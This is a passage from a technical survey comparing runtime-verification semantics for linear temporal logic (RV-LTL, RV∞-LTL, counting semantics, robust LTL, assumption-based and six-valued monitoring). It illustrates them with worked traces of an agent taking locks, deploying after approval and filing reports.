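The important change is in the clause for "or". Let σₙ be the first n steps of the run σ, and call the verdict on a persistence formula good if it is ⊤ or ⊤FG. If the outcome of φ ∨ ψ is open after step n, the formula gets ⊤FG when there is an earlier point t < n such that

- φ ∨ ψ was not good on σₜ, and
- φ was good on all of σₜ₊₁, …, σₙ, or ψ was good on all of them.

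Otherwise it gets ⊥FG. The breakpoint is the latest point t at which the disjunction was not good. It may be t = 0, before the first step, when an open persistence formula counts as not good. The same side must have been good at every step since the breakpoint, so alternation between the two sides no longer goes undetected.

"Until" follows from its unwinding, φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)), with the same clause for "or". On its own, FG a then still gets ⊤FG exactly when a holds at the last step. The disjunction behaves differently on the alternating run:

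| After step | a holds | FG a | FG ¬a | Breakpoint | RV-LTL on the disjunction | RV∞-LTL on the disjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | ⊤FG | ⊥FG | 0 | ⊤p | ⊤FG |
| 2 | no | ⊥FG | ⊤FG | 0 | ⊤p | ⊥FG |
| 3 | yes | ⊤FG | ⊥FG | 2 | ⊤p | ⊤FG |
| 4 | no | ⊥FG | ⊤FG | 2 | ⊤p | ⊥FG |

After step 2, FG ¬a is good, but it wasn't after step 1, and FG a has just failed. Neither formula has stayed good since the breakpoint, so the verdict drops to ⊥FG and step 2 becomes the new breakpoint. The same thing happens at every even step, so ⊥FG occurs infinitely often, which correctly indicates a violation. If a held at every step from step 3 on, FG a would stay good and the verdict would remain ⊤FG.

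(Morgenstern and colleagues print another definition of "until" and state that it is equivalent to the unwinding. It differs slightly. Taken literally, it gives FG a the verdict ⊤FG only after a has held for two steps in a row, so the alternating run would get ⊥FG at every step. Their introduction says that the prefixes of even length get ⊥FG, which fits the table.)

"Until" needs the breakpoint too. In a U (FG b ∨ FG c), suppose that a always holds while b and c hold at alternate steps. If the monitor could choose a new starting point for the second part after each step, it would always choose the latest step. Either b or c holds at that step, so the formula would always appear to hold. Under the unwinding, the verdict correctly drops to ⊥FG at every second step.

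### The convergence theorems

For a persistence formula φ and an infinite run σ, the theorem states:

σ ⊨ φ if and only if [σₙ ⊨ φ] ∈ {⊤, ⊤FG} for all but finitely many n.

If a run obeys the rule, its verdicts are thus all good from some step on, and if it violates the rule, bad verdicts keep occurring forever. The proof is by induction on the formula, and the case of "or" shows what the breakpoint is for. Suppose σ satisfies φ ∨ ψ because it satisfies φ. By induction, φ is good from some step on. The disjunction may still turn bad once after that step, but the breakpoint then moves to where it turned bad. Since φ is good at every step from there, the disjunction stays good. Conversely, suppose the disjunction is good from some step on. The breakpoint then no longer moves. At each later step, one of the two sides has been good ever since the breakpoint, so at least one side has arbitrarily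 long good stretches starting there and is therefore good forever. By induction, σ satisfies that side.

Recurrence formulas are the negations of persistence formulas, so their semantics is the mirror image. A recurrence formula gets ⊤GF when its negation gets ⊥FG, and ⊥GF when its negation gets ⊤FG. The corresponding theorem is:

σ ⊨ φ if and only if [σₙ ⊨ φ] ∈ {⊤, ⊤GF} for infinitely many n.

For the agent with two locks, the negated rule is a disjunction with one side for each lock, stating that the agent at some point takes that lock and then never releases it. On the run where the agent keeps exchanging the locks, the two sides are good in turn, just as FG a and FG ¬a were. The negation alternates between ⊤FG and ⊥FG, and the rule between ⊥GF and ⊤GF. Since ⊤GF occurs infinitely often, the output now correctly indicates a run that obeys the rule.

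### What convergence costs

After step 2 of that run, the verdict is ⊤GF although the agent has just taken lock 2 and still holds it. For a conjunction of two recurrence rules, ⊤GF means that each rule has had nothing pending at some step since the last ⊤GF, but not necessarily at the same step. The verdict therefore indicates progress, but an obligation may still be pending. Stopping the agent at step 2 because of this verdict would leave lock 2 held. RV-LTL's ⊥p is wrong about the infinite run, but it would have correctly warned against stopping there.

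The theorems also guarantee nothing about the verdict at any particular step. Both would still hold if the first million verdicts were replaced with random ones. A supervisor who sees ⊤FG a thousand times in a row can't conclude that the last ⊥FG has passed, since the next step may bring another. Convergence rules out some bad semantics, such as one that approves every trace of an alternating run, but it doesn't measure how far to trust an individual verdict.

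Before monitoring, someone has to determine a formula's class, because the class fixes both its verdicts and the meaning of "next". Morgenstern and colleagues define the classes by a grammar, so a program can check membership from how the formula is written. The recurrence class contains all safety and guarantee formulas and allows conjunctions, so the agent's rules P1, P2 and P3 together need only four verdicts.

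Some rules are neither persistence nor recurrence properties. For example, GF lock → GF report requires the agent to report infinitely often if it takes the lock infinitely often. It is equivalent to FG ¬lock ∨ GF report, one side of which is a persistence formula and the other a recurrence formula. For such a disjunction RV∞-LTL uses five verdicts. Apart from the two settled ones, they are:

- ⊤FG, if the persistence side is good now;
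- ⊤GF, if the persistence side is not good now, but the recurrence side has been good at some step that no earlier ⊤GF has yet reported;
- a single presumptively false verdict in all other cases.

On the agent's five steps (lock, approve, unlock, report, lock), this rule is presumptively false after step 1, since the agent has taken the lock without a report. It gets ⊤FG after steps 2, 3 and 4, at which the agent does not take the lock. After step 5 it gets ⊤GF, because the agent takes the lock again but has filed a report in the meantime. An infinite run obeys the rule if and only if ⊤GF occurs infinitely often or all but finitely many verdicts are ⊤ or ⊤FG. (The paper restates this condition in terms of limits, and the restatement is too generous. It would accept every output without a limit, including one that alternates forever between ⊤FG and the presumptively false verdict, although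 the run then violates the rule.)

A formula can be a conjunction of k such disjunctions, and its verdict is then a tuple with one of the five values for each disjunction. Three disjunctions allow up to 5³ = 125 outputs, and ten allow nearly ten million. Morgenstern and colleagues call this result surprising and leave open whether a smaller set of verdicts would suffice, though they suspect that some formulas need the full set. Every LTL formula has an equivalent conjunction of this form, and they report that nearly all formulas used in practice already fit the grammar. They acknowledge that they have no single semantics for all of LTL. The paper contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence on whether engineers can use such tuples.

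### The last observed state

Amjad and colleagues make a related criticism of RV-LTL, that the presumptive verdict depends on the last observed state. Their example is a flashing light with the requirement GF on, which means that the light must come on again and again. On a finite trace, "eventually on" must hold even at the last step, so the formula is true exactly when the light is on at that step. The verdict therefore switches between ⊤p and ⊥p as the light flashes, even though the light is behaving correctly.

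A stricter rule, GF on ∧ GF ¬on, requires the light to keep flashing. It is the negation of the first example from Morgenstern and colleagues, with "on" in place of a, so RV-LTL gives it ⊥p after every trace, whether the light keeps flashing or is stuck. RV∞-LTL distinguishes the two cases, giving ⊤GF at every second step for the flashing light and only ⊥GF for the stuck one.

The criticism applies fully to rules of this shape, whose finite-trace reading depends only on the last step. It applies less to P2. On the agent's trace, neither lock nor unlock holds at step 2 or step 4, so the two steps are identical for P2. The verdict is still ⊥p after step 2 and ⊤p after step 4, because the agent released the lock in between. Here the presumption summarises the history in a way a supervisor can use.

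### Description or forecast?

A defender of RV-LTL can reply that ⊤p means only that the run would obey the rule if it stopped here, and does not predict how the infinite run will turn out. On this reading, none of the examples is an error. The agent with two locks does hold one of them after every step, and an alternating run would end in one condition or the other if it stopped.

Some of what RV-LTL's inventors wrote supports this reply. In their 2007 paper, Bauer and colleagues explain the favourable verdict on request/acknowledge by saying that "all requests so far have been answered properly", which is a statement only about the past. The conclusion of the 2008 report likewise ties "presumably true" to the absence of a pending request. In his later slides, Leucker describes the open verdicts as forms of "may be" at the current end of the trace.

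Other passages, however, show that readers who took ⊤p for a forecast understood Bauer and colleagues correctly. When they motivate the two new verdicts in the 2008 report, they want one to indicate that the formula is "probably satisfied" and the other that it is "likely to remain unsatisfied". The forecast in the report's abstract also appears in the journal version, *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification*, published two years later.

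One could still appeal to the abstract's condition, "once the system has stabilised", which an alternating run never meets. This defence works for many rules, but it is circular for FG a ∨ FG ¬a. That rule holds exactly when a stabilises, so the verdict would assume what it is meant to determine.

RV-LTL's definition favours the descriptive reading, since a forecast would need evidence about which continuations are likely, such as the past response times on which *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* bases its verdicts. Morgenstern and colleagues have thus refuted a predictive interpretation of RV-LTL more than RV-LTL itself. But the descriptive reading only makes the verdicts true, which doesn't guarantee that they are useful. Under that reading, a monitor for FG a ∨ FG ¬a that always outputs ⊤p is correct but useless.

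### The case for keeping "?"

One response to these problems is not to split the inconclusive verdict. In the 2007 report that preceded RV-LTL's longer presentation, Bauer and colleagues themselves called the three-valued semantics "an adequate interpretation" of a partial observation. On each of the three runs above, LTL₃ outputs ? at every step, and that verdict is always correct. It also doesn't depend on how the engineer wrote the formula, so G X a and X G a get the same verdict. For safety and co-safety formulas without a next operator, splitting ? adds no information.

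The drawback is that for P2, ? never changes and the supervisor learns nothing about the lock. Whether this is acceptable depends on the rule, and for some rules one can find out before the run. If a formula is true on every non-empty finite trace under the finite-trace reading, its monitor can never output ⊥p. If it is false on all of them, the monitor can never output ⊤p. FG a ∨ FG ¬a is true on all of them, while G X a and the rule for the flashing light are false on all of them. For these formulas, splitting ? into ⊤p and ⊥p only adds a constant label, which can mislead. Neither condition holds for P2, but neither holds for the rule for two locks either. From that rule's ⊥p, a supervisor who may stop the agent learns exactly what is wrong, but someone interested in the infinite run would conclude the opposite of the truth.

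## Counts, predictions and degrees of violation

RV-LTL assigns ⊤p or ⊥p by a single yes-or-no test of the trace, so much of the information in the trace doesn't affect the verdict. The verdict on P2 after step 5 is ⊥p whether the agent released every earlier lock within two steps or held one for a thousand. Other proposals use more of this evidence by counting how many objects obey a rule, comparing the current wait with earlier ones, or checking which weaker versions of the rule still hold.

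### Counting the objects that obey a rule

P2 is about one lock. For rules about many objects, Medhat and colleagues add counting quantifiers to RV-LTL in *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics*. Their logic, LTL₄-C, has two of them:

- A≥k x : p(x) ⇒ φ. Of the objects x that satisfy p, at least the share k must satisfy φ.
- E≥l x : p(x) ⇒ φ. At least l of the objects x that satisfy p must satisfy φ.

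The relation can also be >, ≤, < or =. Without a subscript, A means "all" and E means "at least one". All quantifiers stand at the front, followed by an ordinary LTL formula. Only objects that appear in the trace count. One of the examples requires a process to close at least half of the files it has opened:

A≥50% f : intrace(f) ⇒ (opened(f) U close(f)).

To evaluate this rule, the monitor collects the files that the trace mentions. For each file, it keeps only the steps that mention that file and runs an RV-LTL monitor for opened(f) U close(f) on them. It then counts the verdicts and compares the counts with the threshold. LTL₄-C adds the verdicts "currently true" (⊤c) and "currently false" (⊥c) to the four of RV-LTL. For a threshold of the form "at least half", the open verdicts mean the following:

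| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| ⊤c | The files with verdict ⊤ make up at least half |
| ⊤p | They do so only together with the files at ⊤p |
| ⊥p | They do so only if the files at ⊥p count too |
| ⊥c | Even then they fall short of half |

The verdicts are ordered ⊥ ⊏ ⊥c ⊏ ⊥p ⊏ ⊤p ⊏ ⊤c ⊏ ⊤, so "currently" indicates stronger evidence than "presumably". The business-process verdicts CS and CV also use "currently", but they correspond to the weaker ⊤p and ⊥p.

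Suppose the trace mentions ten files. If the process has closed five and still has five open, the verdict is ⊤c, because a closed file permanently satisfies the inner formula. Opening an eleventh file lowers the closed share to 5/11 and changes the verdict to ⊥p. If the process has closed four files and failed to open the other six, the verdict is ⊥c, because those six can never satisfy the formula. This verdict can still change too, since opening and closing two more files brings the share to 6/12 and the verdict to ⊤c. A rule about a share of less than 100% generally never gets a final verdict, because new objects may always appear.

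Rules about a number can be settled. One example allows each user at most three unauthorized login requests:

A x : user(x) ⇒ (E≤3 r : rid(r) ⇒ (login ∧ unauthorized)).

In the trace, Adam makes four unauthorized requests and Jack makes one authorized request. Adam's count has passed three and can't fall again, so his part of the rule gets ⊥. Because the outer quantifier means "all", the whole rule gets ⊥ too. (The worked example gives Jack's part ⊤. By the paper's own definition it should be ⊤c, since Jack could still fail four times. The result for the whole rule is the same.)

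For each object, "presumably" still rests on the finite-trace reading. The quantifier adds evidence from other objects, but this evidence is limited when there are few of them. With a threshold of 95%, one failure violates the rule unless the trace contains at least 20 objects. On long traces, the share of successes responds slowly to new failures because old successes count as much as recent ones. If a web server has answered on 1,000 sockets and then stops answering, the share stays above 95% for the next 52 sockets.

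Medhat and colleagues tested the speed of their monitor but not the usefulness of its verdicts. The monitor sorts the trace by object, runs the monitors for the objects in parallel and combines their counts. They compared a graphics processor (GPU) with one processor core and with all 12 cores. The rules concerned unanswered requests to an Apache web server, the size of uploads to Dropbox, and a cache for YouTube videos. Trace lengths ranged from 16,384 to 8,388,608 events, and each experiment ran 20 times.

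| Case study | GPU speed-up over one core | GPU speed-up over all cores |
|---|---|---|
| Apache | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.78 to 1.59 |
| Dropbox | 1.8 to 3.6 | 0.83 to 1.18 |
| YouTube | 6.3 on average | 1.75 on average |

The Apache traces contained few separate objects, so there was little to run in parallel. The average speed-ups of 7 and 1.75 in the paper's introduction match only the YouTube study. The GPU's clearer advantage is that it frees the main processor. On the YouTube traces, the GPU version used 73% of one core, while the version that ran on all cores used the equivalent of 6.8 cores.

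### Comparing the wait with earlier waits

Bartocci and colleagues also call their logic a counting semantics, but they count steps rather than objects. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* uses the request/acknowledge property as its motivating example. A system receives requests at steps 1, 4 and 7 and grants the first two after exactly two steps. The trace ends at step 7, with the last request open. RV-LTL outputs ⊥p for this trace, as it would if the system had left the request from step 4 unanswered. The new semantics should output ⊤p for the original trace and ⊥p for the one with the unanswered request from step 4.

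For every subformula and every position i in the trace, the monitor computes a pair (s, f). The number s is the smallest number of steps after i at which the subformula could turn out to be satisfied, and f is the same for a violation. The symbol ∞ means that this would take infinitely many steps, and – means that it can't happen. In the order used for minimum and maximum, every number is below ∞, and ∞ is below –. The pairs follow from these rules:

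- An atomic fact gets (0, –) if it holds at i and (–, 0) if it doesn't. Past the end of the trace it gets (0, 0), since it could go either way.
- "Not" swaps the two numbers.
- "Or" takes the smaller s and the larger f, and "and" takes the larger s and the smaller f.
- X φ adds 1 to both numbers of φ at the next position.
- F φ unwinds to φ ∨ X F φ within the trace. Past the end, (–, ∞) replaces X F φ, because only an infinite continuation can violate "eventually". "Until" works in a similar way.

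The prediction compares s with what happened earlier. Consider all positions j < i at which the trace already establishes φ, so that φ has a pair (s′, –) there. The prediction for φ at i is

- ⊤ if s ≤ s′ for at least one such j;
- ⊥ if there are such positions but s is larger than every s′;
- ? if there are none.

The pair and the prediction then determine one of five verdicts, ordered ⊥ ⊏ ⊥p ⊏ ? ⊏ ⊤p ⊏ ⊤. Here a, b and b′ are finite numbers:

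| Pair of φ at i | Verdict |
|---|---|
| (a, –) | ⊤ |
| (–, a) | ⊥ |
| (b, ∞) | ⊤p if the prediction is ⊤, ⊥p if it is ⊥; otherwise from the parts |
| (∞, b) | the complement of the verdict on ¬φ |
| (b, b′) | ⊤p if the prediction for φ is higher than that for ¬φ, ⊥p if it is lower; otherwise from the parts |
| (∞, ∞) | from the parts |

"From the parts" means the monitor unwinds any temporal operator and combines the verdicts on the subformulas. An atomic fact has no parts, so it gets ? when the predictions cancel out. After step 5, for example, the agent has taken the lock at some steps and not at others, so the semantics gives no prediction about whether the agent will take it at step 6.

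For P2, the important subformula is lock → F unlock. After step 5, its pairs at the five positions are (2, –), (0, –), (0, –), (0, –) and (1, ∞). The first pair records the completed wait of two steps, and the three zeros belong to steps at which the agent didn't take the lock. At step 5 the agent has just retaken the lock, and a release could come one step later. That wait would be no longer than the completed one (1 ≤ 2), so the verdict at step 5 is ⊤p. P2 itself has the pair (∞, ∞), so its verdict is the lowest verdict on lock → F unlock at any position, including the one just past the end. This verdict is ⊤p, whereas RV-LTL gives ⊥p.

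The table continues the run for two more steps in which nothing happens. The third column gives the shortest time the current lock could still turn out to take.

| After step | Event | Shortest possible wait | Longest completed wait | RV-LTL | Counting semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | 1 | none | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 2 | approve | 2 | none | ⊥p | ⊥p |
| 3 | unlock | – | 2 | ⊤p | ⊤p |
| 4 | report | – | 2 | ⊤p | ⊤p |
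| 5 | lock | 1 | 2 | ⊥p | ⊤p |
| 6 | none | 2 | 2 | ⊥p | ⊤p |
| 7 | none | 3 | 2 | ⊥p | ⊥p |

"Presumably" now expresses a forecast based on the run itself, that the agent will release the lock because it hasn't yet held it longer than before. The warning at step 7 is more informative than RV-LTL's constant ⊥p. But at steps 5 and 6 the verdict is ⊤p while the agent holds the lock, so the verdict no longer shows whether stopping the agent would leave the repository locked.

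It matters that the comparison uses lock → F unlock rather than F unlock alone. Bartocci and colleagues give a trace that ends at step 6, with requests at steps 2 and 5 and a single grant at step 3. For F grant, the longest earlier wait is two steps, counted from step 1, although there was no request then. For request → F grant, the longest earlier wait is one step, so the request at step 5 is overdue and the verdict is ⊥p.

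### What the predictions get right and wrong

The predictions work well on the runs where RV-LTL's verdict was wrong at every step. For the agent that keeps exchanging two locks, the semantics keeps a separate record of waits for each half of the rule and predicts a release from both, so the conjunction gets ⊤p. The semantics also gives G X a the verdict ⊤p if a has always held. For FG a ∨ FG ¬a, on the run where a holds at every second step, the verdict is ⊥p from step 3 onward, because no stable stretch is longer than the earlier ones. However, there is no theorem that the verdicts converge in the limit, as those of RV∞-LTL do.

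The evaluation consists of ten such examples, which combine nine formulas with short, hand-made traces. LTL₃ gives ? on all ten. Bartocci and colleagues claim that their verdicts closely follow human intuition, but they compare the verdicts only with their own intuition, which disagrees with their semantics on one of the ten. They didn't run the semantics on a real system or check how often its predictions came true, so the examples show how the rule works but not how reliable it is.

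Short traces are a weakness. When the agent takes its first lock, the only earlier waits to compare with are the zero-length ones counted for steps without a lock. The first lock of a run always gets ⊥p until the agent releases it, however quickly the agent works. The verdict also depends on where the trace ends. In the paper's stabilization example, *a* changes its value every two steps and then stays true from step 9 onward. The verdict is ⊥p after step 9, because the stable stretch has just begun, and ⊤p after step 13. Bartocci and colleagues suggest taking the earlier waits from a database of traces, which would give a new run something to compare with.

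The rule can err in two ways when a system's behaviour changes. It uses the longest earlier wait in the trace as its limit, so the limit can only grow. If the agent once kept the lock for 500 steps before releasing it, every later lock gets ⊤p for 500 steps, even if the agent normally needs two. Bartocci and colleagues describe the same problem for a system with a fast and a slow mode, where the waits from the slow mode also set the limit for the fast one. The opposite error occurs when waits keep getting longer. If p holds at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the run satisfies GF p, but each gap is twice as long as the last, so the verdict is wrong about half the time.

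Granting requests sooner can worsen the verdict. Suppose that in the earlier trace, with requests at steps 1, 4 and 7, the system also issues a grant at every step from 1 to 6. The requests at steps 1 and 4 now get their grants in the same step, so the longest wait is zero. The request at step 7 is therefore immediately overdue, and the verdict changes from ⊤p to ⊥p.

The wording of a formula can also change the verdict, even without a next operator. Suppose a holds at steps 1 to 4 and b at steps 1, 3 and 5, and the trace ends at step 6, where neither holds. The formulas G(F a ∨ F b) and GF a ∨ GF b are equivalent in LTL. For the first, the relevant wait is the time until either a or b holds, which was zero at each of the first five steps. A single step without either is therefore too long, and the verdict is ⊥p. For the second, the waits for a and b are recorded separately. Some earlier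 waits for b lasted one step, so GF b gets ⊤p and so does the whole formula. The person who writes the formula therefore also decides, probably without knowing it, which waits the monitor compares.

The settled verdicts are safer, because if the semantics outputs ⊤ or ⊥, LTL₃ outputs the same. But like FLTL₄, the semantics may miss a settled verdict that LTL₃ gives.

### Grading how far a rule fails

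Robust LTL (rLTL), which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced, makes no forecast. It replaces the question of whether a run obeys a rule with the question of how badly the run breaks it. Anevlavis, Philippe and colleagues (2021), in *Being Correct Is Not Enough*, distinguish four ways in which G p can fail on an infinite run. With the case in which it holds, this gives five truth values, each written as four bits:

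| Value | Meaning for G p |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step |
| 0111 | p fails at only finitely many steps, but at least one |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at only finitely many steps, but at least one |
| 0000 | p never holds |

The four bits are the ordinary truth values of G p, FG p, GF p and F p, from the strictest version of the rule to the weakest. If a run satisfies one version, it satisfies all the weaker ones, so a 1 is never followed by a 0.

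The grades are most useful for rules of the form "if the environment behaves, so does the system", such as G a → G g. In LTL, a single failure of a satisfies the whole rule, whatever the system does. In rLTL, the rule gets 1111 only if the guarantee G g fails no worse than the assumption G a. If a fails finitely often, g may also fail, but only finitely often.

In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle and colleagues turn these grades into a monitor. It applies the rule of LTL₃ to each bit separately, with 1 for ⊤ and 0 for ⊥. Any 0s in the output come first and any 1s come last, which allows 15 combinations. Mascle and colleagues prove that 0011 and 0001 never occur for any formula on any trace. The other 13 do occur. On a single run, the output can take at most five different values, since a bit that has changed from ? to 0 or 1 never changes again.

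For G p itself only four outputs occur: ???? before the first step, ???1 if p has held at every step so far, 0??? if it has failed at every step, and 0??1 if it has held at some steps and failed at others. The paper's example is a drone that should always fly stably. If bad weather makes the take-off shaky, the monitor outputs 0???, and once the drone is stable the output improves to 0??1. An LTL₃ monitor would output ⊥ throughout.

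After that, the output can't change. The two middle bits represent whether p holds from some step on and whether it holds infinitely often, and no finite trace can determine either. A drone that wobbled once and then flew steadily for hours gets the same 0??1 as one that wobbles every other second. Mascle and colleagues acknowledge that the middle bits are a weakness. They propose giving the last few steps of the trace a special role, or adding the presumptive verdicts of RV-LTL, but leave both for later work.

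On the agent's five steps, the robust versions of the three rules give these outputs:

| After step | Event | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | ???1 | ???? | ???? |
| 2 | approve | 1111 | ???1 | ???? |
| 3 | unlock | 1111 | ???1 | ???? |
| 4 | report | 1111 | ???1 | 1111 |
| 5 | lock | 1111 | ???1 | 1111 |

The robust monitor helps most with P1, but only on a run that breaks it. If the agent deploys at step 1 without approval, RV-LTL outputs ⊥ from then on. The robust monitor outputs 0???, then 0111 if the approval arrives at step 2. At that point the agent has broken the rule but can't break it again, and knowing this could help someone decide whether to let it continue.

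### What the gain in monitorable formulas means

Mascle and colleagues tested their monitor on the 97 formulas from Bauer and colleagues' experiments. Of these, 54 (55.7%) are monitorable under LTL₃, and all 97 are monitorable under rLTL. The rLTL monitor has more distinct outputs than the LTL₃ monitor for 76 formulas and the same number for the other 21.

The rise from 55.7% to 100% is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because the two percentages use different standards. LTL₃ needs a reachable settled verdict on the formula itself. Under rLTL, it's enough that every trace can lead to at least one settled bit, which may be the bit for the weakest version. P2, for example, counts as monitorable because its last bit becomes 1 at step 2, but that bit means only that at some step the agent either didn't take the lock or took it and later released it. The output is ???1 both after step 4,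 when the lock is free, and after step 5, when it isn't. A supervisor learns more about this rule from RV-LTL, even though its two presumptive verdicts don't count towards monitorability.

For the 43 formulas that LTL₃ can't monitor, its monitor has a single state and outputs ? on every trace. The first bit of the robust verdict agrees with ordinary LTL, except for some formulas with implications. So for most, and perhaps all, of these 43 formulas, the robust monitor can only settle weaker rules than the one the engineer wrote.

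Some formulas are still not monitorable in rLTL. Negation in rLTL gives 0000 if a formula's value is 1111 and gives 1111 otherwise, so it discards the degrees of violation. The robust version of GF s is monitorable because the last bit of its value becomes 1 when s first holds, but the monitor for its negation outputs ???? forever. Mascle and colleagues even give an LTL tautology whose robust version isn't monitorable.

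The extra bits add little overhead. For the 54 formulas that both methods can monitor, the robust monitors are on average about 1.5 times as large as the LTL₃ monitors, and none of the monitors for the 97 formulas has more than eight states. The worst-case bound on size is the same for both methods. Building a robust monitor took around 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for LTL₃, partly because the program starts a Java virtual machine each time.

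rLTL gives no presumptive verdicts, so a settled bit is correct however short the trace. But Anevlavis and colleagues note that the logic distinguishes only between no violations, finitely many and infinitely many. An agent that deploys once without approval and an agent that does so a thousand times before a reviewer steps in both end with 0111 on P1.

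## Verdicts that use assumptions, reachable outcomes or several monitors

The counting semantics estimates how long a release will take from how long earlier ones took. An engineer may know a definite limit, for example that a release always takes at least two steps, or that the agent has only six steps in total. Such knowledge can't change an LTL₃ verdict, because LTL₃ counts every infinite sequence of steps as a possible continuation. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, count only the continuations that a model of the system allows.

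### Continuations that the system allows

The model K describes a set of infinite runs. It can be a detailed design of the system or a single constraint on a few facts. After a trace u, the verdict on φ depends on the runs in K that agree with u:

- × (out of model) if there are no such runs;
- ⊤a (true under the assumption) if there are such runs and all of them satisfy φ;
- ⊥a (false under the assumption) if there are such runs and all of them violate φ;
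- ? otherwise.

If K allows every sequence, × never occurs and the definition is that of LTL₃.

The fourth verdict prevents the monitor from reporting ⊤ merely because the run has left the model. If K is an LTL formula, one could instead run an ordinary LTL₃ monitor for K → φ, but it would output ⊤ for such a run, because K is then false and K → φ is true whatever φ is. Adding a second monitor for K → ¬φ reveals this case, because both monitors output ⊤ only if the run has left the model.

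The algorithm of Cimatti and colleagues also tracks two sets of states, one for the runs of K that satisfy φ and one for the runs of K that violate it. After each step, it moves both sets forward and removes the states that don't fit the observation. The output is × if both sets are empty, ⊤a if only the set for violating runs is empty, ⊥a if only the set for satisfying runs is empty, and ? otherwise.

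### A step budget

Suppose that the agent gets six steps, after which nothing more happens. It also has to save its work before it releases the lock, so a release can come two steps after the lock at the earliest. As a formula, the model is

G(lock → (¬unlock ∧ X ¬unlock)) ∧ XXXXXX G idle,

where idle means that none of the five facts holds. The agent's trace fits this model, since the agent took the lock at step 1 and released it at step 3. The verdicts on P2 are:

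| After step | Event | LTL₃ | RV-LTL | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | ? | ⊥p | ? |
| 2 | approve | ? | ⊥p | ? |
| 3 | unlock | ? | ⊤p | ? |
| 4 | report | ? | ⊤p | ? |
| 5 | lock | ? | ⊥p | ⊥a |

At step 5 the agent retakes the lock. Releasing it takes two more steps, but only one remains, so every run in the model now violates P2. RV-LTL gives ⊥p here, as it did after step 1, when the agent still had time to release the lock. The business-process monitors give CV both times, because they allow continuations of any length. With a budget of seven steps, the verdict after step 5 would still be ?.

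P2 is not monitorable under LTL₃, but with this model its verdict is settled by step 6 in every run. However, a settled verdict is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the agent is faster than expected and releases the lock at step 6, no run in the model matches the trace, and the verdict changes from ⊥a to ×. It then stays × permanently, even though the lock is free.

Cimatti and colleagues order the verdicts by information, with ? at the bottom, ⊤a and ⊥a side by side above it, and × at the top. As the trace grows, the verdict can only move up. Removing runs from the model can also only move it up, so a stronger assumption never delays a settled verdict. Because the order does not measure closeness to true, its meet does not give the verdict of a conjunction. If one formula has ⊤a and another has ⊥a, their conjunction has ⊥a, but the meet of the two verdicts is ?.

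The method refines LTL₃ by changing which continuations count toward the verdict. One could still divide the remaining ? verdicts into ⊤p and ⊥p, as RV-LTL does, by evaluating the property under finite-trace semantics.

### Hidden facts and resets

The same definition covers facts that the monitor can't observe. Each observation is then a condition on the step instead of a complete list of facts, and the verdict depends on every run in K that meets these conditions. One of the tests uses a bottling line with three positions, where a bottle at the last position must contain both ingredients whenever the belt stands still. With a model of the line, the monitor outputs ⊥a soon after a fault at the first position, before the faulty bottle reaches the last.

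A monitor provides no new information once its verdict is settled, so Cimatti and colleagues let the user reset it. The monitor then evaluates the rule from the current step onwards but keeps the information from earlier steps. For example, if the rule is G ¬p and the assumption is that p occurs at most once, the first p gives ⊥a. After a reset at a later step, the verdict is ⊤a because the assumption rules out a second p. If a second p occurs anyway, the verdict is ×. Maggi and colleagues use a reset for business rules that returns the rule to its initial state, which would lose the information that p had already occurred.

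*NuRV*, a tool from Fondazione Bruno Kessler, implements assumption-based monitoring. It accepts finite- and infinite-state models and can generate finite-state monitors as stand-alone code in languages such as C, Java and Python.

### Which settled verdicts are still within reach

Another way to split ? is to ask what the monitor could still find out. The semantics in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* keeps ⊤ and ⊥ and divides the open traces into four kinds:

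- possibly true, if some finite extension of the trace gets ⊤ and none gets ⊥;
- possibly false, if some finite extension gets ⊥ and none gets ⊤;
- possibly conclusive, if some extension gets ⊤ and another gets ⊥;
- inconclusive, if no extension gets either, which makes the trace an ugly prefix.

One computes these six verdicts by checking which settled states each ? state of the LTL₃ machine can reach. This changes only the machine's outputs, so its size stays the same.

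| Formula | Trace so far | RV-LTL | Six-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | no approval or deployment | ⊤p | possibly conclusive |
| P2 | lock free | ⊤p | inconclusive |
| P2 | lock held | ⊥p | inconclusive |
| P3 | no report | ⊥p | possibly true |
| G p | p at every step | ⊤p | possibly false |

The two semantics give verdicts on P3 and G p that seem contradictory but are both correct. While p holds, G p is presumably true because no violation has occurred so far, and possibly false because a violation is the only outcome that a finite trace could establish. Similarly, "possibly true" for P3 means that a monitor could confirm a report but could never confirm that none will come. It doesn't imply that the agent is likely to file one.

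The six-valued semantics does not refine RV-LTL, because neither verdict determines the other. P2 alternates between ⊤p and ⊥p while its six-valued verdict stays the same, and ⊤p appears in the table beside three different six-valued verdicts. ⊤p can also occur with the fourth open verdict. On a trace where only p has held, F r ∨ G p is true under the finite-trace reading, and a later r would settle it as true, but nothing could settle it as false. Negating the formulas gives the corresponding cases for ⊥p, so a monitor that used both semantics would need eight open verdicts besides ⊤ and ⊥.

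The tool Monic classifies whole formulas before a run by the settled verdicts they can reach. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* reports that Monic found 55 of the 97 formulas from Bauer and colleagues' experiments monitorable, one more than Bauer and colleagues had counted by inspecting the monitors by hand. Of these 55, a monitor can detect only violation for 40, only satisfaction for 6, and either for 9. For the 40 where only violation is detectable, nobody needs to write code that reacts to satisfaction. The classification can also expose a misplaced operator. The formula r → (¬u U n) can reach both settled verdicts, but with a stray "always" in front it can reach only ⊥.

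The paper also recommends deleting a monitor once it can no longer reach a settled verdict, which saves memory when a program runs one monitor for each of thousands of objects. For GF r ∨ (¬n → X ¬b), this happens if n does not hold at the first step and b holds at the second, because only GF r can then make the formula true and no finite trace can settle GF r. The monitor for P2, however, would be deleted before the first step. The paper accepts this consequence and says that monitoring a similar formula "adds no value", which is true only if nobody needs the presumptive verdicts.

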